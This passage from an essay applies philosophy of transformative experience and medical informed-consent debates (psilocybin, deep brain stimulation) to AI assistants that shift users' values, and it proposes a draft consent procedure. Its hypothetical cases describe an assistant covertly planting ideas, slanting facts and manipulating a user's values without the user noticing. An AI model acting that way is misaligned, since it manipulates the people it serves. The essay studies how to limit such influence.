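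The main real-life example is a couple who are healthy, can afford a child, and want to decide by thinking about what having one would be like. The argument of Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, runs roughly as follows:

1. To choose rationally, people must be able to give each possible outcome at least an approximate value.
2. If they choose by what parenthood would be like for them, its value depends mostly on that experience.
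3. Only having a child teaches someone what having their own child is like.
4. Before they have a child, they therefore cannot give parenthood even an approximate value.
5. So they cannot rationally decide on this basis to have a child, or to remain childless.

The first step comes from decision theory, which calculates the value of an option by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. A bet with an even chance of winning $105 or losing $100 is worth 0.5 × 105 − 0.5 × 100 = $2.50 on average. If nobody knows what the prize is, nobody can calculate this sum. More cautious rules have the same problem. Someone who wants the option whose worst outcome is least bad still has to know how bad each outcome is.

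Personal transformation adds a further difficulty, because becoming parents would change the preferences by which the couple judge the outcome. One response is Pettigrew's method, which gives weight to the preferences of both their present and future selves.

Paul objects only to the modern idea that people should decide whether to have children by imagining how the new life would feel. Paul does not say that having children is a mistake, and allows that people can choose rationally on other grounds, as when a farming family needed more workers.

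### What a strict limit would forbid

Paul's argument is about people choosing for themselves, but it also raises a problem for this limit on AI. If the limit required people to know what the new life is like from the inside, no AI could explain parenthood well enough to someone without children. The same would be true of a religious conversion, or of love for an art form unlike any the person knows. An AI that kept to the limit could not encourage any of these changes, even though many people are grateful to a friend who encouraged them to make one.

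The ban would also favor discouragement over encouragement. An AI can easily explain that a baby is expensive and disrupts sleep, but not what it is like to love one's own child. It could therefore warn a couple about the expense and lost sleep, but never encourage them to have a child. Yet Paul's argument counts just as much against rejecting parenthood because of how one imagines it.

The ban no longer applies if people only have to restate the explanation and apply it. Someone without children can say in their own words that parents often put a child before a career, and can predict that as a parent they might turn down a job abroad. They would pass the test, although Paul would say they had missed something essential. Whether this matters depends on how much people need to know about an experience before they can judge it, and Paul's critics think they need to know much less than she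 claims.

### Evidence from similar experiences

Elizabeth Harman, in *Transformative experiences and reliance on moral testimony* (2015), denies that parenthood is unimaginable to people without children. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Harman cites people who have cared for a much younger sibling or watched a close friend become a parent. Meena Krishnamurthy adds babysitting and raising a cat as relevant experiences. Nate Sharadin argues that people can also draw on experiences such as tiredness and lack of money, which are familiar to philosophy graduate students.

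Paul answers that babysitting teaches people how to hold a baby or change a nappy, but doesn't produce the bond with their own child or the hormonal changes that come with it. In reply to Harman, Paul also suggests that if someone's earlier experience was close enough, that experience, rather than becoming a parent, was the transformative one. This preserves the definition, but leaves it unclear how many prospective parents are in Mary's position. It also means an AI could not work from a list of forbidden subjects, since parenthood might be fairly easy to explain to a woman who brought up her brothers and very hard to explain to an only child.

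In *What Imagination Teaches*, Kind (2020) argues that skilled imaginers can combine familiar experiences to imagine ones they have never had. Someone might start from an afternoon of babysitting and work up, in stages, to imagining being a parent. Kind considers experience the best teacher but says imagination "comes in a close second". Nomy Arpaly has a lower opinion of imagination and blames its failures for much of the apparent mystery of such experiences. People also overrate their own imagination, as when a family refuses to believe how bad a depressed relative feels.

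Paul (2019), in *Reply to Symposiasts*, remains sceptical that a film about the Vietnam War can teach viewers what the war was like, and invites anyone who disagrees to tell a veteran that it taught them. The veteran would be right to object, but a viewer can still learn enough about combat to want to avoid it. Paul's argument is stronger for someone blind from birth who is considering an operation to gain sight, since nothing in their experience resembles seeing.

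*Transformative Experience* (Villiger, 2024), a review of the debate, cites a meta-analysis which found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. This weakens the claim that transformative outcomes are uniquely unpredictable. However, predicting how one will feel differs from predicting what one will come to care about.

### Knowing the value of an unknown experience

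Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, accept that Mary cannot know what a new experience is like, but deny that this prevents her from knowing its value. In their example (the "mystery box" in the Stanford entry), a funfair has a "Mystery Closet" where customers have an extremely rare experience. Entry is free, and thousands of people have gone in and all greatly valued it. Mary has no idea what happens inside, yet she has an excellent reason to go in. Similarly, people who have never been tortured know that they should not accept torture for a couple of dollars.

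They also object that Paul's argument would rule out rational choice in almost every decision. A first date, for example, has some chance of leading to parenthood. If one possible outcome of unknown value is enough to prevent a rational choice, Mary cannot rationally accept or decline the date.

Paul agrees that Mary can rely on the customers, but thinks that parenthood is different because people value it so differently. Dougherty and colleagues reply that conflicting evidence is a familiar problem, which would arise even if everyone knew what parenthood was like. They seem right. If so, an AI has to tell the person how others have reacted, how much those reactions vary, and how little anyone can say about how this person will react, but it does not have to convey an indescribable feeling.

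It is hard to know which group's statistics apply to a particular person. Sarah Moss, who defends Paul's conclusion, imagines that 50% of people who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who plans to decline one cannot conclude that her own chance is 50%, and neither can a woman who has not decided. How someone experiences parenthood may likewise depend on traits that nobody has thought to record. An AI with data on millions of users could sort people more finely than any survey, but it could still miss a trait that matters.

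Paul's strongest reply concerns personal transformation. People who have had a frontal lobotomy seem happy and content afterwards, but that is no reason to have one. If the experience itself makes people glad they had it, their gladness is not independent evidence that it was good for them. The Mystery Closet avoids this difficulty because nothing suggests that it changes what the customers care about. Testimony can therefore make up for not knowing what an experience is like, but it is much less reliable when the experience has also changed the person giving it.

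Harman raises a related problem with the testimony of parents. Parents are glad that their particular children exist, which is reasonable even if having children made their lives worse. When asked whether parenthood was worth it, they may confuse this gladness with having a better life. Harman still thinks it is generally reasonable to rely on what people report about the value of their own lives. That is fair for parents, whose reasoning is intact and who often complain freely, but it would be rash to rely on the reports of people whose new values came from a persuasive AI.

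### Choosing in order to find out

Paul also objects that relying on statistics leaves out the person who is choosing. Many of the surveys Paul reviews find that parents with children at home are, on average, less satisfied with their lives than people without children. Sally has always believed that a child would make her happy. Paul thinks that if she decided against having one purely because of the surveys, she would be ignoring her own feelings in a bizarre way. Dougherty and colleagues see nothing bizarre in this, since the surveys are evidence about how Sally herself is likely to feel. A choice can be her own because it aims at what she wants, even if she did not predict by imagination whether she would get it.

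For Paul, an authentic choice is about more than happiness. People should recognise that the experience may remake them, and ask whether they want to discover who they would become. They can answer this without knowing how the new life will feel. They can also refuse, which Paul compares to the Savage claiming the right to be unhappy in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Someone who refuses Dracula's offer to make them a vampire may accept that they would have been happy as one and still prefer to stay human.

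This proposal has found little support. The Stanford entry notes that having a child out of curiosity takes no account of the child. Villiger reports the criticism that curiosity cannot settle a choice between two transformative options, since someone deciding between a monastery and the army would discover a new self either way. Villiger also describes a problem with the proposal's consistency, which is that if the unknown feel of an experience could outweigh every other consideration, it could outweigh the value of discovery too.

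McQueen (2017) argues in *Choosing to be changed* that people should look first at their commitments, values and social roles. McQueen imagines Julia, a doctor in a small English town who is considering work in a hospital in war-torn Syria. She might go to find out how it would change her. But being a doctor also gives her reasons to go that hold whatever the work turns out to feel like, and she can explain them to the people her decision affects. An AI could discuss such reasons with Julia before she leaves, because they start from what she already values.

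An AI that only asked users whether they wanted to discover a new self could use that question to promote any change. Elsa may have joined the cult of jazz partly because she was curious about who she would become. A wish for discovery therefore cannot replace an explanation of the process and its effects. Paul's account does support the rule's other half, that the person's objection should block the change. If someone would rather stay as they are, an AI's forecast that they will be happy afterwards does not overcome that objection.

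### Callard on aspiration

Agnes Callard, in *Aspiration* (2018), criticises Paul's proposal because a bare desire for discovery gives people no way to value one discovery over another. Callard describes people trying to acquire a particular value that they only partly understand. She calls their reasons proleptic, meaning that they are provisional and aimed at a good of which these people have only an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp" (quoted in the Stanford entry).

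The entry's example is someone who wants to become a wine connoisseur. At the start, they cannot say what they should notice in a glass of wine, and may only suspect that the people who talk about it so eagerly have found something. That suspicion is a good enough reason to attend one tasting, but a poor reason to devote years to wine. At the tasting they might learn to notice acidity, which gives them a slightly better reason to attend another. They may eventually love wine for its own sake, for reasons they could not have understood when they began.

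A change of this kind can be rational at every stage even though nobody could have fully explained it at the beginning. At each stage, the person needs only a reason for what they do next and a rough idea of where they are going. Having that rough idea distinguishes aspiration from drifting, in which people do not see that their small decisions are leading anywhere. Callard thinks parenthood often fits this pattern too. By the time a couple decide to try for a baby, they have usually spent a long time thinking and learning about it, so the decision is one moment in a longer change.

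Callard's account works best where the change is gradual. According to the Stanford entry, cases of aspiration usually lack the sharp break of a standard transformative experience, so the theory may not help with the hardest cases. *Expanding transformative experience* (Carel and Kidd, 2019) does not discuss Callard, but the cases it describes also limit the scope of her account. Accidents, serious illness, war and forced migration transform people who never aspired to such changes. Many people also live under too much pressure to deliberate calmly about who to become.

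A more troubling difficulty is that people can aspire to bad things. A recruit to a violent movement may sense that its members have found a purpose and want to understand it. He too partly grasps something he takes to be good, and each meeting improves his understanding of it. A proleptic reason can justify looking into a value, but it is weak evidence that the value is worth having.

### Explaining the kind of change and its usual results

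One way to repair the limit is to let the AI describe the kind of change and what usually follows from it, without having to convey how it feels. This could help with the earlier example of the forest's defender who, after years of meditation, comes to experience the forest as part of themselves, a change that took 600 minutes to explain.

Under this repair, the AI could say, if the evidence supported it, that people who practise for years often report feeling less separate from their surroundings. It would add that some find this frightening, that the practice takes an hour a day, and that many lose interest in their careers. The defender could restate all this within ten minutes. An AI that can reliably bring about a change must be able to predict something about it, so it should always have something to report. The Stanford entry similarly argues that nudges could hardly work on transformative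 choices if those choices were wholly unpredictable.

Where possible, the AI should describe a change's results in terms of things the person already cares about. Paul notes that a man blind from birth who gains sight will probably find his way around less well than before, and that his relationships with his family may change. He can weigh these effects without knowing what seeing is like. He also learns more from them than from a report that most patients are pleased, because pleased patients judge by their new preferences.

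Accurate reports can mislead if they come from the wrong people. Suppose that 1,000 people take up meditation. After five years, 300 are still practising, and 270 of them are glad they started. Of the 700 who gave up, only 140 are glad. The AI could truthfully tell the defender that 90% of long-term meditators are glad they began, but only 41% of everyone who began are glad. It should give the 41% figure, because the defender does not yet know which group they will belong to.

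More seriously, this repair makes nearly everything easy to explain. It takes two minutes to tell someone that they will drink blood, avoid the sun and enjoy both. A limit measured in minutes would then restrict very little, and the person's right to object would have to provide most of the protection. Yudkowsky's idea of spread, meaning how unpredictable the outcome is, can provide some of the missing protection. The less anyone can predict how this person would turn out, the less the AI should press them, however short the explanation is. In the meditation example, most people gave up and few of those were glad they had tried, so the AI might mention meditation but should not urge it.

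### Exempting changes the person starts

The second repair extends the exception for Giang, who wanted to become less serious before any AI was involved. If the forest's defender reads a monk's memoir and asks the assistant how to begin meditating, the assistant could teach them without first explaining where years of practice might lead. Farbod Akhlaghi argues that we have a moral duty not to interfere when people choose transformative experiences to discover who they will become. An AI that declined to teach meditation would not be interfering in a strong sense, but its refusal could have much the same effect if people depend on it for most of their learning.

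The exemption depends on who started the change, and an AI can make it look as though the user did. Suppose that in March the assistant mentions, during a conversation about stress, that some people who meditate among trees stop feeling separate from them. In April it recommends a novel about a hermit. In May the defender asks how to begin. They believe the idea was theirs, and they have a proleptic reason of the kind Callard describes. But the assistant supplied the first inkling of the new value, and under a simple exemption it could now promote the change without explaining anything.

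A ban on planting such inklings would be absurd, because any book recommendation could plant one. Daniel's love of jazz began when a friend took him to a concert, and a lonely teenager might first hear of astronomy from an assistant. Banning only deliberate planting would not be enough, because an assistant might learn to plant inklings from user approval without anyone intending it.

A comparison group could show how often the assistant causes such a change. If 8% of the assistant's users and 2% of search engine users became interested in learning meditation within a year, the assistant would account for about three-quarters of its users' interest. For an individual, the conversation history can show who raised the subject first and how often it came up.

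The exemption should therefore not apply when the AI introduced the idea. The assistant could still help the defender, but before teaching them to meditate, it would have to tell them that it first mentioned meditation in March and describe the usual results. The rule would sometimes be wrong in either direction. The defender may have heard about meditation from a neighbour years earlier, and another user may have got the idea from a friend whose own assistant had suggested it.

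Sometimes neither the person nor the AI starts the change. For example, someone newly diagnosed with a serious illness may already be losing interest in work and old quarrels when they first talk to an AI about the illness. The AI could still influence whether they become more religious, more generous or more bitter. An exemption based on who started the change gives no guidance here, so the AI should follow the ordinary rule for any direction it would actively encourage.

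### Allowing a gradual trial with a way back

The third repair replaces some of the missing explanation with experience. The defender could attend a weekend retreat, then meditate daily for a month, then stop for two weeks and decide whether to continue. Before each stage, the assistant would have to explain only that stage and where the whole series might lead. This suits aspiration well, because each stage helps the person better understand what they are considering. It also follows Ullmann-Margalit's advice on big decisions.

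A trial can still mislead someone about what comes later. The Stanford entry describes how love develops through coffees and dinners, none of them transformative, until someone looks back after decades and realises they could not have imagined the bond. A weekend of meditation shows the defender only what a weekend is like. If the change they might regret doesn't appear until the fifth year, an easy first month could make them too confident.

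A person may also be unable to reverse a change even when no one prevents them. Paul shares Ullmann-Margalit's doubt that undoing an action also undoes its effect on the person. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science raises the open question of whether people who undergo a transformation can lose access to what their experiences were like before it. If they can, the defender might be free to stop meditating but no longer able to remember properly why they would want to. The trial would then have left them unable to make the comparison it was meant to allow.

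The person who decides whether to go on has already changed, as in the case of Gandhi and the pills. To reduce this problem, the defender could write down at the start what would count as a reason to stop, such as seeing much less of their old friends, and ask one of those friends to watch for it. The trial should end unless the defender chooses to continue. Otherwise the assistant could keep it going through reminders and encouragement without the defender ever really making the decision.

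Some changes cannot be tried out first. A single session of psychedelic therapy may have lasting effects. A cochlear implant works best if a deaf child receives it before about the age of three, so parents have to decide before the child can try anything. A couple can learn something by looking after a niece for a month, but they cannot try having a child of their own. In such cases, an AI can still describe what usually happens and help people talk to parents who are happy with their choice and parents who are not. It should not encourage either option, because it cannot help them reverse the choice if its forecast is wrong.

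## Obtaining consent to a change of values

Doctors ask patients to agree to treatments that may change what they care about. Their procedure, informed consent, is the closest existing model for an AI that expects to change a user's values. Ethicists disagree about whether it works for psychedelic drugs, and much of their argument also applies to AI.

### The elements of informed consent

Jacobs (2023), in *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy*, lists five elements that lawyers, doctors and philosophers commonly use:

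- competence: the patient is able to make this decision
- disclosure: the doctor tells them what the treatment involves
- understanding: they grasp what the doctor has told them
- voluntariness: nobody forces or pressures them
- consent: they give permission

Patients need to understand only what is material, meaning whatever could reasonably affect their decision. This includes a risk of infertility but not the gauge of a needle.

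Outside medicine, the standard for valid consent is much lower. A customer who orders champagne in a club without asking the price has consented to pay for it. A supplier who cuts prices because a dominant supermarket threatens to stop buying has still made a valid agreement. The standard is higher in medicine because patients give up important protections to someone who knows far more than they do. AI companies also know far more than their users, but someone who clicks "accept" on an assistant's terms of service consents much as the customer in the club does.

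### The case for telling patients more

In psychedelic therapy, a patient takes a drug such as psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms, usually with psychological support. In November 2026, the company Compass Pathways finished applying to the US Food and Drug Administration for approval of its version of psilocybin, according to *COMP360 Psilocybin NDA Submitted to FDA for Treatment-Resistant Depression* (Derman, 2026). It is competing with another developer, Usona, for the first such approval of a psychedelic (Parrish, 2026, *Will the first approved psychedelic become a blockbuster?*).

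Smith and Sisti (2021) argue in *Ethics and ego dissolution* that psilocybin requires an "enhanced" consent process. A doctor prescribing a common antidepressant can cover the main side effects in a few minutes. But an atheist treated with psilocybin may come to believe in God, a change they would have considered a loss beforehand. Mentioning this possibility may not be enough, because the atheist may accept that other people have religious experiences but assume they would never take one seriously themselves.

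Smith and Sisti suggest telling patients that they may become more spiritual whatever they believe now, and that their families may come to see them as different. The doctor would then ask, "Would any of these changes be difficult for you?" Smith and Sisti also want to treat the preparatory therapy sessions as part of consent, so that patients can return to these questions several times.

One objection is that the warnings could weaken the treatment, since psilocybin may work partly by making people suggestible. Smith and Sisti reply that this suggestibility is material information, because some patients will not want a drug that makes them more likely to accept beliefs they would otherwise reject. The same reply would apply if a company feared that an honest warning would make its AI life coach less effective.

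### Permission and a choice that fits one's values

Jacobs thinks informed consent has two purposes. One is to give permission, without which surgery would be an assault. The other is to help patients choose what fits their values. If a Jehovah's Witness agrees to an operation without realising that it involves a blood transfusion, the doctor has failed to help them do this.

Jacobs holds that enhanced consent can secure a patient's permission for psychedelic therapy but can't ensure that the choice fits the patient's values. This view relies on Paul's argument about transformative experience, which applies because the treatment may change those values. In one trial of psilocybin for quitting smoking, the participants smoked an average of 18 cigarettes a day and had tried to quit seven times, yet those who succeeded often said afterwards that quitting was one of the least important effects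 of the treatment.

Jacobs argues that it is not enough to tell patients that part of the experience is impossible to convey. On this view, patients either understand the material facts or they don't, and doctors would not accept such ignorance about any other treatment. This standard is stricter than it needs to be, since a patient can know that their priorities may change, and roughly how, without knowing what the new priorities feel like.

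Jacobs would allow the therapy but still require the patient's permission, add the fuller warnings, and perhaps call the patient's decision a "reflective commitment" instead of informed consent. He also points out that doctors legitimately treat unconscious patients in emergencies, so treatment can be justified without informed consent.

If Jacobs is right, an AI company should not claim that its users have chosen their new values in light of their old ones. It can still ask users for permission to take a risk with their values. The most defensible version of the explanation limit already requires something close to such permission.

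### Knowing what one wants to leave behind

In *Giving Consent to the Ineffable*, Villiger (2024) argues that many patients can meet even Jacobs's higher standard because they know what they want to escape. Villiger contrasts them with one of Paul's examples, a saxophonist blind from birth who is considering an operation to gain sight. His music and sense of who he is depend on hearing and touch, so the operation threatens a life he likes. A person with severe depression, however, wants their outlook to change.

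To consent, such a patient needs to know roughly how likely the treatment is to help or harm them, and how much, but does not have to imagine the experience. Villiger cites a meta-analysis in which 57% of patients responded to psychedelic therapy and 45% went into remission. At Johns Hopkins University, 0.9% of 250 participants had negative symptoms after their sessions.

These figures come from closely supervised trials that excluded people with psychotic or bipolar disorders, and Villiger warns that ordinary clinics may do worse. He also concedes that many smokers may be unable to give informed consent. If quitting seemed unimportant to them afterwards, smoking had probably not been making them miserable, and they had misjudged what the treatment would mean for them.

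Another weakness of the response rates is that they measure how many people's symptoms eased, not how many people welcomed their new values. The argument would cover a user who asks an AI to help them become less bitter after a divorce, but it does not help with the forest case, because the forest's defender is not trying to stop caring about wild places. A contented user can give permission, but does not have the bitter user's reason to give it.

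### Change through later choices

In *Transient or transformative?* (Journal of Medical Ethics, 2026), Caporuscio questions the assumption that the drug causes most of the change. Caporuscio argues that in most cases the session only begins the process, and that lasting change depends on what patients decide to do when they are sober. Caporuscio's summary, *The trip is not the transformation*, compares this process to falling in love, which happens through many small decisions. It also mentions a study in which people who took ayahuasca, a psychedelic brew, at retreats reported deep inner changes that their friends and families did not observe.

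On this view, the person who signs the consent form is still the same person after the session and can accept or reject the ideas that came up in it. The argument is plausible, although Villiger notes that people may remain unusually suggestible for some time after taking the drug.

A person's later choices offer less reassurance about a change of values when it came from an AI assistant than when it came from a drug. The patient makes those choices without the drug, but a user may make them with the assistant's help. For example, a user who had campaigned to protect a forest from a building project might ask the same assistant whether to resign from the campaign, and then have it write the resignation letter. Later choices can only show that a change is the user's own if the user makes some of them without the assistant.

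### What the trials measured

There is less evidence that psychedelics change people's values than this debate might suggest. Jacobs cites an early pooled analysis in which 18% of participants said their values had changed for the better and 5% said for the worse.

The best controlled evidence comes from *Effects of psilocybin on personality, psychiatric symptoms, and values* (Kerr-Gaffney, Myrtle and colleagues, 2026). It analyses a trial funded by Compass Pathways in which 89 healthy volunteers took 10 mg of psilocybin (30 people), 25 mg (30) or a placebo (29). The volunteers later rated how much 50 of their attitudes had changed since the session, from −2 (strongly decreased) to +2 (strongly increased). The table gives the average ratings after 85 days.

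| | Placebo | 10 mg | 25 mg |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 attitudes | 0.10 | 0.49* | 0.47* |
| Appreciation of life | 0.16 | 0.78* | 0.67* |
| Concern for others | 0.15 | 0.53* | 0.66* |
| Concern with worldly achievement | 0.01 | −0.24* | −0.09 |

An asterisk marks a difference from placebo whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues asked the volunteers after the session whether these attitudes had changed, but did not measure them beforehand. People who can tell that they have taken a psychedelic may expect to have changed. The volunteers also completed a standard personality questionnaire before and after the session, and the psilocybin groups' results did not differ from the placebo group's.

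Personality results in patients are also mixed. *Effects of psilocybin therapy on personality structure* (Erritzoe, Roseman and colleagues, 2018) studied 20 people with treatment-resistant depression who received psilocybin. Three months later they were less neurotic and more extraverted, but the study had no comparison group. *Personality change in a trial of psilocybin therapy v. escitalopram treatment* (Weiss, Ginige and colleagues, 2023) compared 30 depressed patients who received psilocybin with 29 who received escitalopram, a common antidepressant. Personality changed in both groups, and the changes did not differ significantly. *Effects of Ayahuasca on Personality* reports that openness to experience rose in some psilocybin studies but not in others.

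Smith and Sisti argued from early data that psilocybin changes personality more than ordinary antidepressants do. The trial comparing it with escitalopram does not support this, though it was too small to rule out a difference. If there is no difference, doctors may be telling patients too little about antidepressants, which would be a reason to extend fuller warnings to other treatments rather than drop them for psilocybin.

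### Comparing answers with the device on and off

Deep brain stimulation allows a check on consent that drugs with lasting effects do not, because doctors can switch the current off. Surgeons place electrodes in the brain, most often to treat movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease, and a device in the chest supplies the current. In some patients, the current also affects mood, thinking or willingness to take risks.

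*On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making* (Meier and D'Sa, 2025) proposes asking these patients twice about later treatments, once with the device on and once with it off. Its fictional patient Ruth has Parkinson's disease and bowel cancer. With the device on, her mood is low and she does not want a difficult operation that might remove the cancer. With it off, she feels able to face the operation. Both times she can understand, retain and weigh the information and communicate a decision, so she meets the legal test of capacity in England and Wales.

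If the two answers match, the doctors can proceed. If they differ, Meier and D'Sa describe five options:

- follow the answer the patient gives in their usual state
- follow the latest answer
- follow the earliest answer
- record the patient's reasons in each state and show them to the patient in the other
- redesign the treatment options until the patient chooses the same one in both states

Meier and D'Sa do not recommend one option for every case. They expect the exchange of reasons to give the most detailed picture, but it takes a lot of time, and the patient can only compare the reasons while the device is either on or off.

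The nearest equivalent for someone who relies on an AI is a break from discussing the issue with any AI. In December, the forest's defender could write down what they think of the building project and why. After a month's break, they would write down their view and reasons again before rereading the first version. If the two versions differed, they could compare the reasons and ask a friend to help.

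Matching answers would be less reassuring than they are for Ruth, because most effects of brain stimulation fade within hours of switching off the current, while values that an assistant has shaped over a year may not change back when the user closes the app. For the same reason, Meier and D'Sa consider their check impractical for treatments with longer-lasting effects, such as electroconvulsive therapy. A break from the assistant can reveal an opinion that depends on its continuing encouragement, but detecting slow drift requires a comparison with what the person wrote in January.

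People don't always give the better answer without the technology either. Another of Meier and D'Sa's fictional patients, Margaret, has epilepsy, and without stimulation her seizures make it hard for her to weigh complex information. A user with a reading disability may need an assistant to understand the planning documents, but could take the break with a human helper or a different assistant. A company should not force its users to take a break, just as doctors cannot force competent patients to switch off their devices.

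### Preferences about how one's preferences change

*Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) draws attention to people's preferences about how their own preferences may change and what may change them, which it calls preference-change preferences. For example, a smoker who wants to lose the craving might accept help from a support group but not hypnosis.

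*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) proposes that a recommender system should ask users before showing them something that would change their preferences, much as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content before they watch it. The system shouldn't block every change, because people want some of them. For example, one author dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them.

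A film rating describes what is in the film, whereas an AI would have to predict how its influence will affect a particular person, which is much harder. But people can say which kinds of influence they accept even when nobody knows what the effects will be. In January, the forest's defender could accept arguments from both sides and reject any one-sided selection of facts. Anyone who later found the slant in the assistant's answers could then see that it broke this instruction, even though the company had not intended the slant or foreseen its effect.

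Ashton and Franklin identify a loophole in which a system could first change how users feel about being influenced and then obtain their permission honestly. A dated record of the user's earlier instructions makes this harder to do unnoticed. Ashton and Franklin also suggest that a recommender tell users what it thinks they like, such as musicals from the 1970s, so that users can correct it. In June, an assistant could tell the forest's defender that it now assumes they care more about jobs than about wildlife, which might be their first sign that anything had changed.

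### When a later self objects to an earlier commitment

People can also try to bind their later selves, as Gandhi could by swearing to take no more than five pills. Under the law that Meier and D'Sa describe, the later self's choice generally prevails, since a competent patient can override a decision they made earlier.

An earlier decision carries more weight when the later self is not competent. Meier and D'Sa describe a man with Parkinson's disease who could not make decisions while his stimulator was on, and had to live in a psychiatric hospital. With it off, he could make decisions, but his movement symptoms were debilitating. His doctors consulted him with the device off, and he chose to have it switched on again and live in the hospital.

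The forest's defender is competent in December, so this case does not tell us how to handle theirs. Smith and Sisti offer a better guide in their discussion of therapists who hold a patient's hand during a psychedelic session. If the patient agreed to this beforehand but refuses it during the session, the therapist must not touch them, even if the drug has impaired the patient's judgement. If the patient declined beforehand but asks for it in distress, the therapist may agree, ideally after consulting a second therapist. A refusal therefore takes effect at once, while new permission given under the influence of the drug needs a check.

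An AI could follow the same pattern. If the forest's defender allowed an influence in January and objects in August, the assistant should stop that day. If they prohibited it in January and want to lift the prohibition in August, the assistant should wait a month and avoid the subject unless they raise it. An independent person should then ask them again.

In August, the user may resent waiting because of what they wrote in January, when they had different values. The complaint is fair, but the commitment restricts only the assistant. The user can still read, argue with neighbours and change their mind, and they can lift the prohibition after a month if they still want to. A commitment that made the assistant keep arguing for the forest over the user's objections would be much harder to justify, because that would be lock-in. The independent person should also be able to shorten the wait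 if, for example, a controlling partner dictated the January instruction.

### A draft consent procedure

Together, these proposals and the earlier findings on persuasion give a procedure for an AI that expects to change a user's values. None of the papers proposes this procedure, and nobody has tested it.

1. The company asks for consent if it intends to promote a value change, or if studies with a comparison group show that its assistant tends to cause one that a reasonable user would care about. It does not ask about trivial shifts in taste, because users would soon agree to every request without reading it.
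2. Someone independent of the company tells the user which values may change, in what direction, by what means and with what usual effects on people's lives. They also explain how uncertain the forecast is, how many people regretted the change, whether it can be undone, what the company gains, and how to get the same help without the influence.
3. The user restates this in their own words and applies it to a new example, such as how they might vote on a different building project. A month later, the independent person briefly checks that they still understand it and asks for a decision. Until then, the assistant does not promote the change.
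4. The user allows the influence, refuses it, or allows only certain methods. Silence counts as refusal, and a user who refuses keeps the same service at the same price. The user also writes down what they care about now and stores it where the assistant cannot edit it.
5. The permission expires after a year, or sooner if a new model changes the forecast. Before renewing it, the user can take a break from discussing the subject with the assistant. They then reread their original statement and hear about all the changes since.
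6. The user can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. The assistant stops promoting the change that day and offers an account of what has already changed, but does not try to restore the old values unless the user asks.

In the forest case, the disclosure might include this: "Over the next year, you may come to care less about wild places and more about local jobs. You probably won't notice. Most people who changed this way say they are happy with it, but we asked them only after they had changed."

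The procedure requires explicit permission, which is slightly stricter than requiring that the user understand and not object. The extra step is worthwhile because a company could easily mistake silence for agreement. The user only has to accept the risk of acquiring the new value and does not have to want it.

Withdrawal is the weakest step. Jacobs quotes two writers who compare psychoanalysis to religious conversion, where "after the conversion, one doesn't want to be any different." By December, the forest's defender may see no reason to withdraw. The annual renewal partly compensates for this because it makes them look at the January statement even if they are content.

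Independent explainers would also be expensive for a service with millions of users, and many companies would find it cheaper to remove the influence. Removing it would be good in the forest case, but a loss if the assistant had been making people more patient with their children.

### Where the comparison with medicine fails

A patient takes psilocybin on a known day, after discussing what it may do. An AI assistant's influence is spread over hundreds of conversations about everyday matters such as rent and family, so there is no obvious time to ask for consent. Villiger points out, in discussing psychotherapy, that gradual change has the advantage of letting people reconsider after each stage and stop. But people in therapy know that the sessions may change their outlook, and someone asking an assistant about the town budget has no reason to expect that.

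Jacobs and Villiger both stress that a clinician is also a fiduciary, someone who must act in the interests of a more vulnerable person who relies on them. An AI company has no such general duty to its users, and it may profit from the influence it is asking them to accept. Legislators could impose this duty on companies whose assistants give personal advice. Without it, the company would still decide when to ask for consent and what evidence to collect, even if someone independent explained the change to the user.

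In medicine, consent is only one of several protections. Compass Pathways ran three trials with more than 1,000 participants before asking regulators to approve its drug, whereas AI companies release new models every few months without similar trials of how they affect people's values. A patient who refuses a drug usually avoids its effects. But if an assistant makes thousands of a town's residents care less about a forest, the town may approve a building project there, and residents who refused the influence will lose the forest too.
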